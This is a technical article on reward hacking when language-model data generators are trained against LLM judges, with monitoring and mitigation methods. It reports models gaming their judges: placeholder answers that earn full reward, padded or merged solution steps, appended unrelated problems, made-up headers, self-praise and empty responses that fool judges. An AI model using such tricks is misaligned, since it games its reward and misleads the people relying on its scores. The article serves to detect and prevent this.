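In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to propose research ideas. This task is open-ended, like generating synthetic data, although the ideas were not used to train another model. The generator proposed a method for each research question, which came from a published paper. A judge based on gpt-oss-120b compared the proposal with the paper's abstract and gave a reward of 1 if the core method matched and 0 otherwise. Training used a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, and had no KL penalty.

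Early versions of the judge rewarded very long ideas, vague ones, and detailed ones that missed the question. In the strangest exploit, the generator produced only a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." The judge was given both the question and the real abstract, so it filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning. It then compared that idea with the abstract, found a good match and gave the generator the full reward.

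A judge for exam questions could have the same weakness if the publisher supplied a model question for comparison. Checking that the output contains a question would block this exploit. The other exploits are harder to block with a rule because vague or irrelevant text can look like a normal idea.

### A stricter judge

Salimi and colleagues tried more than 50 judge prompts and several judge designs. They tested them on 177 ideas from their training runs, including exploits. Seven experts had labelled the ideas. The researchers cared more about precision (the share of ideas accepted by the judge that the experts also accepted) than recall (the share of good ideas that the judge accepted), because training can exploit ideas that the judge wrongly accepts.

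| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Keyword overlap | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| List of required elements | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Single grader | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Novelty review in several stages | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 |

In the last design, two copies of gpt-oss-120b each broke the methods down and compared them, then responded to the other's assessment. A third copy read their discussion and made the decision.

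The perfect precision is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge accepted only about 17 ideas. Its accuracy of 78% implies that about 56 of the 177 ideas were good, and its recall was 0.30. A judge with a true precision of 84% would have about a 5% chance of getting all 17 right. Salimi and colleagues ran the test five times, but always on the same ideas, which they had also used to choose between prompts and designs. This reuse makes the result optimistic, as with the judge that Wahi tuned on 15 directories.

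Low recall also makes training slower. Suppose 10% of a generator's ideas are good. With a perfect judge, 57% of groups of eight would contain at least one rewarded idea. If the judge rewards only 30% of the good ones, that share falls to 22%, and the other groups provide no training signal.

Training against the strict judge improved the ideas. Experts rated proposals for 30 open research questions from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had written them. Average novelty rose from 2.83 for the original 14-billion-parameter model to 3.43 for the trained one, and effectiveness rose from 2.93 to 3.38. Feasibility fell slightly, from 3.29 to 3.13.

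Part of this improvement may come from selection, because the trained model generated ten ideas for each question and selected the one it rated most novel. In a separate test scored by a language model, the original model's novelty score was 3.77. The trained model scored 4.14 with one idea and 4.28 with the best of ten, so selection accounted for about a quarter of the gain in that test.

Salimi and colleagues also trained the generator with PPO. According to the same kind of evaluator, PPO lowered novelty to 3.56, while GRPO raised it to 4.14. Effectiveness was 4.24 with PPO and 4.46 with GRPO, but PPO's ideas were more feasible (4.09 versus 3.82). One comparison on one dataset is too little evidence to prefer GRPO for data generators, especially since PPO worked for both document generators.

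### The experiments side by side

Some other generators are trained without a judge of quality, but their rewards have other weaknesses. R-Zero rewards its problem writer most when the solver's answers split evenly. An ambiguous problem can cause such a split as well as a difficult one can, so the writer could earn the full reward without producing anything worth practising. Both Sun and colleagues and Fan and colleagues reward their generators for expected usefulness to a student.

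The table compares the five experiments that used learned judges. Arrows show values before and after reinforcement learning.

| Experiment | Generator | Judge | Algorithm | Independent measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and Riedel | Recurrent network | Question-answering model and language model | REINFORCE | Human ratings | Fluency 3.34 → 3.05, relevance 3.12 → 2.75 |
| Hosking and Riedel | Recurrent network | The same two and an adaptive discriminator | REINFORCE | Human ratings | Fluency 3.34 → 2.89, relevance 3.12 → 2.82 |
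| Xie and colleagues | Recurrent network | Question-answering model | Policy gradient with a fixed baseline | Human ratings | Answerable questions 67% → 46% |
| Xie and colleagues | Recurrent network | Relevance classifier | Policy gradient with a fixed baseline | Human ratings | Answerable questions 67% → 70%, unreadable ones 11.8% → 4.4% |
| Xu and colleagues, medical abstracts | 3B language model | Embedding similarity | PPO | Student accuracy | GPT-2 33.0% → 36.9%, BERT-small 16.9% → 16.3% |
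| Xu and colleagues, medical abstracts | 3B language model | Embedding similarity with a quality gate | PPO | Student accuracy | GPT-2 33.0% → 38.3%, BERT-small 16.9% → 17.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | 1B language model | Language model that checks eight attributes | PPO | MAUVE | Better control, sharp fall in MAUVE |
| Hu and colleagues | 1B language model | The same | PPO with an anchor | MAUVE | Better control, MAUVE stayed high |
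| Salimi and colleagues | 14B language model | Early versions of the judge | GRPO variant | Researchers' reading of outputs | Empty placeholders earned the full reward |
| Salimi and colleagues | 14B language model | Two analysts and an evaluator | GRPO variant | Expert ratings | Novelty 2.83 → 3.43, feasibility 3.29 → 3.13 (best of ten ideas after training) |

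## Detecting overfitting while training runs

The judge score can't show whether the model is exploiting the judge, so the publisher needs other measurements during the run. Automatic checks take little effort and can cover every checkpoint. Teachers' ratings and student training take more effort, so the publisher can save them for checkpoints where something seems to change. Most of the evidence on these checks comes from question-answering models trained with GRPO.

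### Before the first update

The publisher first sets aside about 300 textbook sections that training will not use. The untrained generator writes a question for each section, as does every later checkpoint, using the same sampling settings. For the first batch, the publisher records the scores from the training judge and a second judge, the average length, the formats, the share of near-duplicates, and the frequency of each flaw listed in the audit before training. Teachers rate a sample. Several student models, each with a different random seed, then train on a full dataset from the untrained generator. Their average score is the baseline, and the spread among their scores shows how large a later difference must be to exceed random variation.

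This is also the time to set the alarm thresholds, because it is tempting to explain away a bad reading after spending compute on 300 steps.

### A judge from another family

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240. Claude's score then declined from its peak of 31.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak by step 600.

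Overfitting shows up when the two judges' scores start moving in opposite directions, whatever the size of the gap between them. A stricter judge gives lower scores from the start, and Yang and colleagues argue that a constant difference in strictness can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. But the second judge's errors can change as the model changes, so the researchers also read the outputs. Answers from late in training were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists.

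In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they looked only at the criteria the judge had newly accepted as met and measured the share that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

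A second judge that uses the same rubric can't detect problems the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it graded by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it graded without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less concise and less accurate. The publisher should sometimes show the second judge an old and a new question for the same textbook section and ask which is better, without giving it the rubric.

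Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a script measures how likely the same model is to write them without it:

Δ = average of [ log *p*(*y* | prompt) − log *p*(*y* | prompt and rubric) ], per token

Δ is normally negative, and moves towards zero as what the model writes without the rubric gets closer to what it would write with the rubric. In all four main runs, Δ had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. Δ presumably can't reveal faults in the rubric, and nobody seems to have tried it on a data generator.

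### When both judges are wrong

A second judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as an effective number of independent judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The main set contained ten judges, made by giving two prompts to each of five small open-weight models. Their average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer in about 92% of pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

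Choosing another provider may therefore not be enough. On this test, the errors of frontier judges from different providers correlated at 0.42 on average, and those of three Gemini models at 0.40. The correlation between frontier judges and small open-weight judges was only 0.07. The small judges were right on 66% of the test's pairs, so they are poor at grading single questions, but their average over 300 questions might still show a trend that a second frontier judge misses.

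Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in 71 models that answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models shared more errors. For an exam generator, the danger is a wrong answer key that both judges accept. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language-model judges also repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a different type of judge.

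Judges also favour models trained on the outputs of the judge itself or of a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias with pairs of students. One student was trained on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts and the other on Gemini 1.5's, and GPT-4o and Gemini each judged the two students against each other. If a student wins 60% of comparisons according to the related judge and 40% according to the other, its average win rate is 50%. The related judge's figure is 10 points above that average, an excess of 10/50, or 20%. The leakage score is the mean of this excess over both students.

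| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer had trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, different model | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series | 2.8% |

The smallest students, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, showed the most leakage. The leakage score was only 5.2% when students learned from the models' preferences through DPO instead of imitating their answers. DPO is closer than imitation to training against a judge, although reinforcement learning may optimize more strongly for the judge's preferences.

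A judge with a low score isn't necessarily neutral. The score compares two judges only with each other, so GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which scored about zero, may have the same preferences. Much of the leakage came from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic cues, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The publisher could have a model rewrite old and new questions in one plain style before the second judge compares them.

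### Length, format, variety and KL divergence

A script can count words, headers and typical openings in the model's output at every checkpoint. This catches drift early but doesn't show whether the drift is harmful, and it misses wrong facts in normal-looking questions. In Yang and colleagues' science run, every answer late in training reached the length limit, which a word count would have shown.

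Combining format counts with the second judge's scores gives a more specific alarm. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias by adding a bonus for a feature such as self-praise. They dated exploitation from the first step at which the biased score had diverged from the score without the bonus and the feature was common among the highest-scoring outputs. In the six runs with exploitation, it began between step 68 and step 478, so a run that shows no exploitation at step 300 may still develop it later.

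The publisher doesn't know in advance which feature to count. Wang and colleagues had a language-model agent look for it by comparing early and late outputs, without access to the unbiased scores. The best version of the agent estimated when exploitation began to within 20 steps on average, though it was 82 steps late in one run. Simpler monitors that read one step at a time missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Each run had only one planted bias, so exploitation that arises naturally may be harder to find.

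To track variety, a script can measure the share of questions that have a near-duplicate, but this share rises with the number of questions compared. Suppose any two questions have a 1-in-10,000 chance of being near-duplicates. About 5% of questions would then have a near-duplicate in a sample of 500, compared with about 86% in a dataset of 20,000. The publisher should compare checkpoints on samples of equal size, then measure the share again on a full-size dataset from the chosen checkpoint.

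Average distance between embeddings is less useful. Schaffelder and Gatt measured it at 0.971 for human answers and only slightly lower, 0.951, for synthetic ones, even though the synthetic answers clearly overlapped more in wording. Vocabulary growth is also easy to track, and their synthetic text gained new words more slowly than the human text as the collection grew.

The training software usually logs the KL divergence, and a sudden jump in it is a reason to look at the outputs. The model can overfit the judge even when the divergence is low, as the earlier example of the lost topic showed.

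### Reading and rating questions

Teachers should read the 50 questions with the highest judge scores, because exploits are concentrated there. If 5% of the top-scoring questions use some trick, a teacher who reads 50 of them has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. This can reveal tricks that no script was counting, but the top-scoring questions are a poor guide to the typical question.

For that, teachers rate a random sample on a scale from 1 to 5. The sample mixes questions from several checkpoints and hides both their origin and their scores. The number of questions needed per checkpoint is

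*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the ratings and *δ* the fall to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With a standard deviation of 1 point and a fall of 0.3, *n* is 15.68/0.09, or 175 after rounding up. Two checkpoints therefore require 350 ratings, or almost six hours at a minute each. With only 30 questions per checkpoint, the test could reliably detect only a fall of about 0.7.

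Pairing the ratings, by having both checkpoints write questions for the same textbook sections, reduces the number needed. If the two ratings for a section correlate at 0.5, 88 sections are enough.

Human ratings can reveal errors that both judges share, if teachers notice them. The ratings don't reveal repetition across the dataset, and the textbook experiment with salience ratings suggests that they may be a poor measure of how much students learn from a question.

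### Su's case and how to investigate an alarm

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a warning sign that appeared in an ordinary project of sixteen GRPO runs, covering four models and four reward mixtures. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and GPT-4o compared its answers with reference answers. Around step 400, the model's accuracy as graded by GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions outside the training data, began to climb from about 5% to about 95%. No other run showed a similar rise.

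Su first checked whether the answers contained the reference answer. On a fixed set of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of answers correct, but only 6.7% of all answers contained the reference, compared with 8.0% for the untrained model. By this measure, the model had not improved. (The post's summary gives 6.7% as a share of the answers marked correct, but its table shows that it is a share of all answers. About 15% of the answers marked correct contained the reference.) The post does not explain why the training curve had reached 95%.

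To rule out noise, Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five more times. The average score was 33.1% and varied by less than a point between gradings. Su then compared formatting across the runs. On HotpotQA, 59% of the suspicious model's answers had headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run. A made-up "Key context" section appeared in 55% of the suspicious model's answers.

Finally, GPT-4o was told to reformat answers from several models without changing the content, and then graded them again. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The suspicious model's score fell by 4 points on HotpotQA but rose by 10 on SimpleQA, which fits poorly with the claim that it had already found the style the judge scores highest. When a different model did the reformatting, the suspicious model's score fell slightly on both. A reformatter may also correct some answers, so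 it would help to repeat the reference check on the reformatted versions.

Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one that has the judge check only whether two answers mean the same thing, and reports no exploitation in many later runs. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Only 1 run in 16 went wrong with the old prompt, so an equally vulnerable prompt would need 47 runs before the chance of seeing no failures fell below 5%. The evidence is also weak because the new judge is used for both training and evaluation.

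The publisher can follow the same steps. Exam questions have no reference answer, so it would first check whether a teacher can confirm the answer key from the textbook section.

### When to stop

No study has tested a complete set of thresholds for data generators. The following values are a reasonable start.

| Check | When | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Second judge | Every 25 steps | Score falls twice in a row while the training judge's score rises |
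| Length, format, known flaws | Every 25 steps | One feature appears in over half of the 50 highest-scoring questions |
| Near-duplicates | Every 100 steps | Share passes 10% |
| KL divergence | Every step | Sudden jump |
| Reading the top 50 | Every 100 steps and after any alarm | Five or more questions use the same trick |
| Blind ratings | After any alarm | Average falls by 0.3 |

An automatic alarm should pause the run rather than end it. If the ratings are still good and the reader finds no trick, training can continue. If they confirm a problem, the publisher stops the run and returns to an earlier checkpoint.

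A fixed stopping point is a poor substitute for separate evaluations. *EvalStop* (2026) compares stopping rules for a platform that runs many training jobs. Stopping every job at a fixed point cut off 64.5% of the healthy ones, while a rule based on separate evaluations cut off 1.5%. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the jobs that were exploiting their reward.

### Training students on data from before and after

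The decisive test is whether a student model learns more from the trained generator's data than from the untrained generator's. Both generators write the same number of questions from the same prompts, and identical students train on each set with the same settings. If the trained generator's questions are longer, the publisher should repeat the test with equal amounts of text, since the extra text alone could help the student.

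The comparison should include the student before any training on synthetic data, because some datasets can make the student worse, as Kim, Suk and colleagues found. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote existing programming examples, the share of the gap closed was −11.2%.

Each dataset needs several students trained with different seeds. If students' scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points across seeds, the difference between two checkpoints has a margin of ±2.2 points with one seed per checkpoint and ±1.0 with five. More seeds don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of exam questions. If one student is right and the other wrong on 20% of a 2,000-question exam, that choice adds a margin of about ±2.0 points.

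The test given to student models should have a fixed answer key. Kim, Suk and colleagues tested students' instruction-following on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, where language models grade the answers. Li and colleagues point out that such benchmarks often rely on GPT-4, so preference leakage may explain part of GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these two (46.1% of the gap closed, against 40.1%).

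Even a good exam can miss problems outside the material it covers. Schaffelder and Gatt also sent harmful requests to their fine-tuned models. Ordinary training data, human or synthetic, could weaken the models' refusals, but with synthetic data the output quality tended to stay high, which makes harmful answers more usable. A biology exam would not detect the weaker refusals. General benchmarks can also reward the exploit. Wang and colleagues trained a model with a bonus for self-praise. It scored lower on an instruction-following test than a model trained without the bonus (23.7 against 33.3), but higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 against 8.5). The publisher should therefore add a small set of harmful requests and a test from another subject.

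### Choosing among five checkpoints

In this invented run, each checkpoint generated 20,000 questions. Teachers rated 175 questions from each checkpoint, and student accuracy on 2,000 real exam questions is averaged over five seeds.

| Step | Training judge (1–10) | Second judge (1–10) | Teachers' rating (1–5) | Near-duplicates | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.10 ± 0.15 | 3% | 54.1% |
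| 100 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 3.45 ± 0.15 | 4% | 57.6% |
| 200 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 3.62 ± 0.15 | 7% | 60.4% |
| 300 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 3.66 ± 0.15 | 19% | 57.2% |
| 400 | 9.0 | 6.6 | 3.31 ± 0.15 | 34% | 53.8% |

The publisher should use step 200. The training judge scores step 400 higher, but the teachers' rating falls by 0.35 between steps 300 and 400, more than the margin of ±0.21 for a difference between two ratings. Students trained on data from step 400 also do no better than those trained on the untrained generator's data.

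Choosing between steps 200 and 300 is harder. The second judge and the teachers both rate step 300 slightly higher, but the teachers' difference of 0.04 is well within the margin of error. But by step 300 the share of near-duplicates has risen from 7% to 19%, and student accuracy is 3.2 points lower than at step 200, more than the combined margin of about ±2.2 points from seeds and exam questions. Student accuracy at step 200 is also 2.8 points higher than at step 100.

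Could the publisher have seen the problem without training students? *Better Call Reward* (2026) proposes a measure that compares the two scores' gains since the start:

gap = training judge's gain − *a* × independent measure's gain

The factor *a* comes from the first part of training, when both scores should still reflect the same improvement. The training judge's score gained 1.4 points by step 100 and the second judge's gained 0.9, so *a* is 1.56. The gap is then 0.2 at step 200, 0.8 at step 300 and 1.9 at step 400. The gap gives a warning at step 300, while the second judge's score is still rising. The paper's other measure, the correlation between the two scores over a recent window, is less reliable because it also drops when both scores level off, leaving only noise.

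Replacing the near-duplicates in the step 300 data with newly generated examples might make that data competitive, but only training another round of students could confirm this. The publisher picked the best of five results, so 60.4% is probably a little too high. A fresh set of exam questions would give a fairer figure.

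## Limiting exploitation

Returning to an earlier checkpoint undoes a bad run but leaves the judge's blind spots in place, so the next run is likely to fail the same way. To prevent this, the publisher has to change how it uses the judge, what else the reward contains, or the judge itself. Filtering usually takes the least work, and retraining the judge takes the most.

### Filtering instead of training

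The publisher can leave the generator as it is and use the judge only to choose among its outputs. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) does this after turning web documents into more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers. An off-the-shelf judge with 3.8 billion parameters grades each pair from 1 (off topic) to 5 (answers the request without vague or repetitive content), and only pairs graded 4 or 5 are kept. The judge also removes garbled instructions, and answers that the source document doesn't support.

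Selection limits exploitation because it caps how much more common a flaw can become. Best-of-*n* multiplies the frequency of any kind of output by at most *n*, and keeping the best quarter multiplies it by at most four. Suppose 5% of the untrained generator's questions open with a long clinical story and the judge always prefers those. Best-of-8 would raise their share to 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, whereas reinforcement learning could raise it to 100%. A flaw that appears in one question in 10,000 would still appear in fewer than one in 1,000 after best-of-8.

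The gains from best-of-n sampling are also limited. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If half the variance in the judge's scores is noise, picking the highest-scoring of eight samples raises true quality by 0.71 × 1.42, or about one standard deviation. Best-of-16 takes twice as much compute and adds another quarter of a standard deviation.

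Filtering could cost more than training if the publisher uses a commercial judge that charges for each rating. To get 20,000 questions with best-of-8, the publisher has to generate and score 160,000, while the PPO runs by Xu and colleagues needed at most 25,600 ratings. The difference hardly matters with a small judge on the publisher's own machines.

A filter also can't select good questions that the generator doesn't write. If 2% of the generator's questions are good, it needs 114 attempts for a 90% chance of writing at least one. For some textbook sections, the best output may be no question. In about 5% of the final training examples for Patel and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter generator, the instruction template didn't fit the document and the correct output was empty.

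Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDS*, tested filtering alone and filtering followed by refinement. A small generator (0.5 billion parameters), trained on private data, wrote questions and several answers to each. A reward model of the same size chose the best answer to each question, and the filter kept only the highest-scoring pairs, repeating them to restore the original amount of data. In refinement, the generator compared the best and worst answers and wrote feedback, which the 7-billion-parameter student used to write new answers. The reward model then scored these new answers.

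| Student's training data | Medical answers (ROUGE-1) | Financial answers (ROUGE-1) | Programs correct at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 23.9 | 18.8% |
| Synthetic data, no judge | 16.2 | 15.0 | 25.5% |
| Filtering only | 22.7 | 14.1 | 22.3% |
| Refinement only | 20.4 | 17.9 | 23.0% |
| Filtering and refinement | 27.8 | 24.4 | 32.4% |

(ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with a reference answer.) Filtering alone helped with medical questions but not with finance or programming. Wang and colleagues suggest that students overfit when the filter leaves few examples. The reward model's training may also have contributed. It learned from pairs in which the better answer came from the dataset or the trained generator, and the worse one from the generator before training. It therefore never had to distinguish the trained generator's good answers from its bad ones, which is what the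 filter needs it to do.

Filtering should be enough if the publisher needs one dataset, can afford the ratings and has a generator that already writes good questions fairly often. The filter should keep the highest-scoring question for each prompt instead of applying one cutoff to the whole dataset, because a single cutoff would remove topics that the judge scores slightly lower.

### A gate

A gate pays the reward only if the output passes a second check:

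reward = judge score × (1 if the output passes, 0 if it fails)

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, needed a gate when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO. A 14-billion-parameter judge read each solution and accepted or rejected it. Without a gate, the model learned to attempt the problem and then add an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the judge graded the added problem and accepted the solution. With judges that checked individual steps of a solution, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero.

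Rahman and colleagues then rewarded a solution only if it contained exactly one marked answer and no text after it. With this check and the best judge, the model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.5% before reinforcement learning and 43.9% when it trained on the correct answers. Such a check takes a few lines of code and almost no compute.

A wrong answer key in an exam question is harder to detect. The publisher could have a small model answer each question five times using the textbook section and require at least three answers to match the key. The table shows four invented questions for one prompt. The advantage is the reward minus the group mean, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

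| Question | Judge score | Matching answers | Advantage without gate | Reward with gate | Advantage with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and useful | 7 | 5 | +0.5 | 7 | +2.75 |
| Learned wording, wrong key | 9 | 0 | +2.5 | 0 | −4.25 |
| Clear but dull | 6 | 5 | −0.5 | 6 | +1.75 |
| Vague | 4 | 3 | −2.5 | 4 | −0.25 |

With the gate, training makes the question with the wrong key less likely instead of reinforcing it more than any other. A weighted sum might not achieve this. If the judge score counted for 80% and the share of matching answers, on a ten-point scale, for 20%, the question with the wrong key would get 7.2. Training would still reinforce it because the group's average is 6.5.

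The last row shows a side effect of the gate. The zero lowers the group's average, so the vague question is barely penalized. A strict gate, like a strict judge, can also leave many groups without any reward. If half the questions pass, only 0.4% of groups of eight get no reward, so the publisher should choose a threshold that at least half of the untrained generator's questions meet.

Gates can miss problems too. In this example, trivial questions would pass most reliably because any model can answer them, so the generator may learn to write easier questions. The publisher should track difficulty during the run.

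### An anchor

An anchor, like the one Hu and colleagues used, is a fixed set of good outputs that the generator keeps imitating during reinforcement learning. The total loss is the PPO loss plus a weighted imitation loss, the average of −log *p*(*y*) over the anchor texts.

The imitation loss protects variety better than a KL penalty does. In the earlier example, the judge scores two equally common topics at 1.0 and 0.8. When the second topic falls from 2% of the outputs to 0.01%, the KL divergence from the reference model rises only from 0.60 to 0.69 nats, and it cannot exceed log 2. If half the anchor texts are about the second topic, the imitation loss rises from 1.27 to 3.91 nats above its minimum, and it would grow without limit if the topic disappeared.

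With an anchor weight of 0.05 and no KL penalty, the second topic would settle at 11% of the outputs, or about 2,190 of 20,000 questions. A KL penalty with the same weight would leave 360 questions on that topic. This calculation ignores the limits of the network and the optimiser, but it may help explain why the anchor kept the generated abstracts realistic when PPO's KL penalty had not.

Selecting anchor texts with the judge can reduce the variety of topics and make flaws more common. Hu and colleagues used the best of nine texts for each list of attributes. If the prompt allows two equally likely topics and the judge always scores one higher, the other appears in the anchor only when all nine candidates are about it, which happens 0.2% of the time. The prompt should therefore fix the topic before the judge selects anything. If 5% of candidates have a flaw that raises the judge's score,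 up to 37% of the anchor texts will have it, and the generator will learn it from both parts of the loss. Teachers should read a sample of the anchor before training.

Hu and colleagues generated the anchor candidates in about 3.5 hours, far less time than the reinforcement learning took. But the judge had to score every candidate, and that scoring may cost the publisher more than the GPUs.

### Penalties and bounded rewards

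If the generator pads its questions, the obvious response is to subtract something for length. But the form of the penalty matters, as the other exploits in *ScalePRM* show. One reward combined the judge's verdict on the whole solution with its verdicts on the steps:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × (1 if the judge accepts the solution, otherwise 0)

A rejected solution with four correct steps out of five gets a reward of 0.32. Adding 15 trivial but correct steps brings the count to 19 out of 20 and raises the reward to 0.38. The model learned to split simple arithmetic into many steps. One problem that took it 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later.

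Another formula divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, so a correct step in a ten-step solution earned a tenth of a point. The model learned to put the whole solution into a single step. Rahman and colleagues found both problems in versions of the reward that had no penalty on the number of steps. Rewarding only the final verdict, for outputs that passed the format gate, also avoided them. This gave 41.1% on three test sets, compared with 44.0% for the best reward that used the steps.

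A penalty for every word can be too small or too large. If the judge overrates length by 0.02 points per word, a penalty of 0.01 still rewards padding, and a penalty of 0.03 rewards cutting necessary words. A safer rule penalises only questions outside the normal length range of real exam questions, say 20 to 80 words. This rule takes almost no computation, but it covers only features that someone has thought to count, so the generator may switch from adding words to adding technical terms.

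Bounded rewards limit how much the generator can gain from any extreme score. One way is to pass the reward model's score *s* through a curve that flattens out:

bounded reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s* − *s*₀)))

Here *s*₀ is the score of a typical question from the untrained generator. Raising a question's score from *s*₀ to *s*₀ + 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from *s*₀ + 4 to *s*₀ + 5 adds only 0.01. The generator therefore earns more reward by improving an ordinary question than by raising an already high score, which is more likely to reflect an error by the judge.

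GRPO largely undoes the effect of bounding the reward, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which stretches the small differences out again. To avoid this, the publisher would have to remove that division or use PPO. Even then, bounding doesn't change the order of the scores, so a question with a story still gets a higher reward than a better question without one.

### More votes and more judges

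Having a judge write out its reasoning and vote several times can make it harder or easier to fool, depending on the model. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that compare an answer with a reference, measuring how often each accepted ten responses with no content, such as single punctuation marks and generic opening phrases. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote out its reasoning and voted five times, its average acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%. For the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. The test changed reasoning and voting together, so it doesn't show which was responsible.

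Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked better. The 72-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate for empty responses fell from 87.6% to zero on school mathematics problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on broader reasoning questions. A judge that sees the question may solve it and grade its own solution, much as the judge in Salimi and colleagues' experiment filled in a missing research idea. An exam publisher could similarly avoid giving the judge a model question for comparison.

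Voting helped Rahman and colleagues prepare training data for a judge. They had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on each step. These verdicts agreed with their own labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. But when the 16 votes came from the model in training and the most common answer earned the reward, the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time, and training collapsed after 150 steps.

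Different judges make more independent errors than repeated runs of one judge. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2024) tests using the lowest score from several reward models. Suppose three judges give a story question 9, 8 and 4, and a plain one 7, 7 and 7. The averages are equal, but the plain question's lowest score is 3 points higher. If all three judges favor stories, taking the lowest score doesn't correct that shared bias. *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes this limit.

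Later measurements by Hossain and colleagues are consistent with this, since their three frontier judges were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Using three judges also requires three sets of ratings. Taking the lowest score penalises any question on which the judges disagree, including good but unusual ones, so it may reduce variety.

### Training the judge on its known failures

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem with empty responses when one of their training runs collapsed. The model had begun writing only short opening phrases, which its 72-billion-parameter judge accepted. To fix this, they had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer and labelled it incorrect. They added these examples to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and trained new judges, called Master-RMs, on the combined data. None of the ten test responses appeared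 in the added examples.

| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on the 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B, trained on all 180,000 examples | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. The last two rows show the effect of the added examples. Most of the improvement over the original 7-billion-parameter model came from ordinary training, but the added examples removed nearly all the remaining errors and hardly changed the judge's agreement with people. They also protected the judge against punctuation marks, although the examples contained only opening sentences.

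These tests used fixed responses, so they don't show which exploits a model would learn over hundreds of steps of training against the new judge. Zhao and colleagues point out that phrases at the end of an answer, such as claims to have checked the result, may need separate study.

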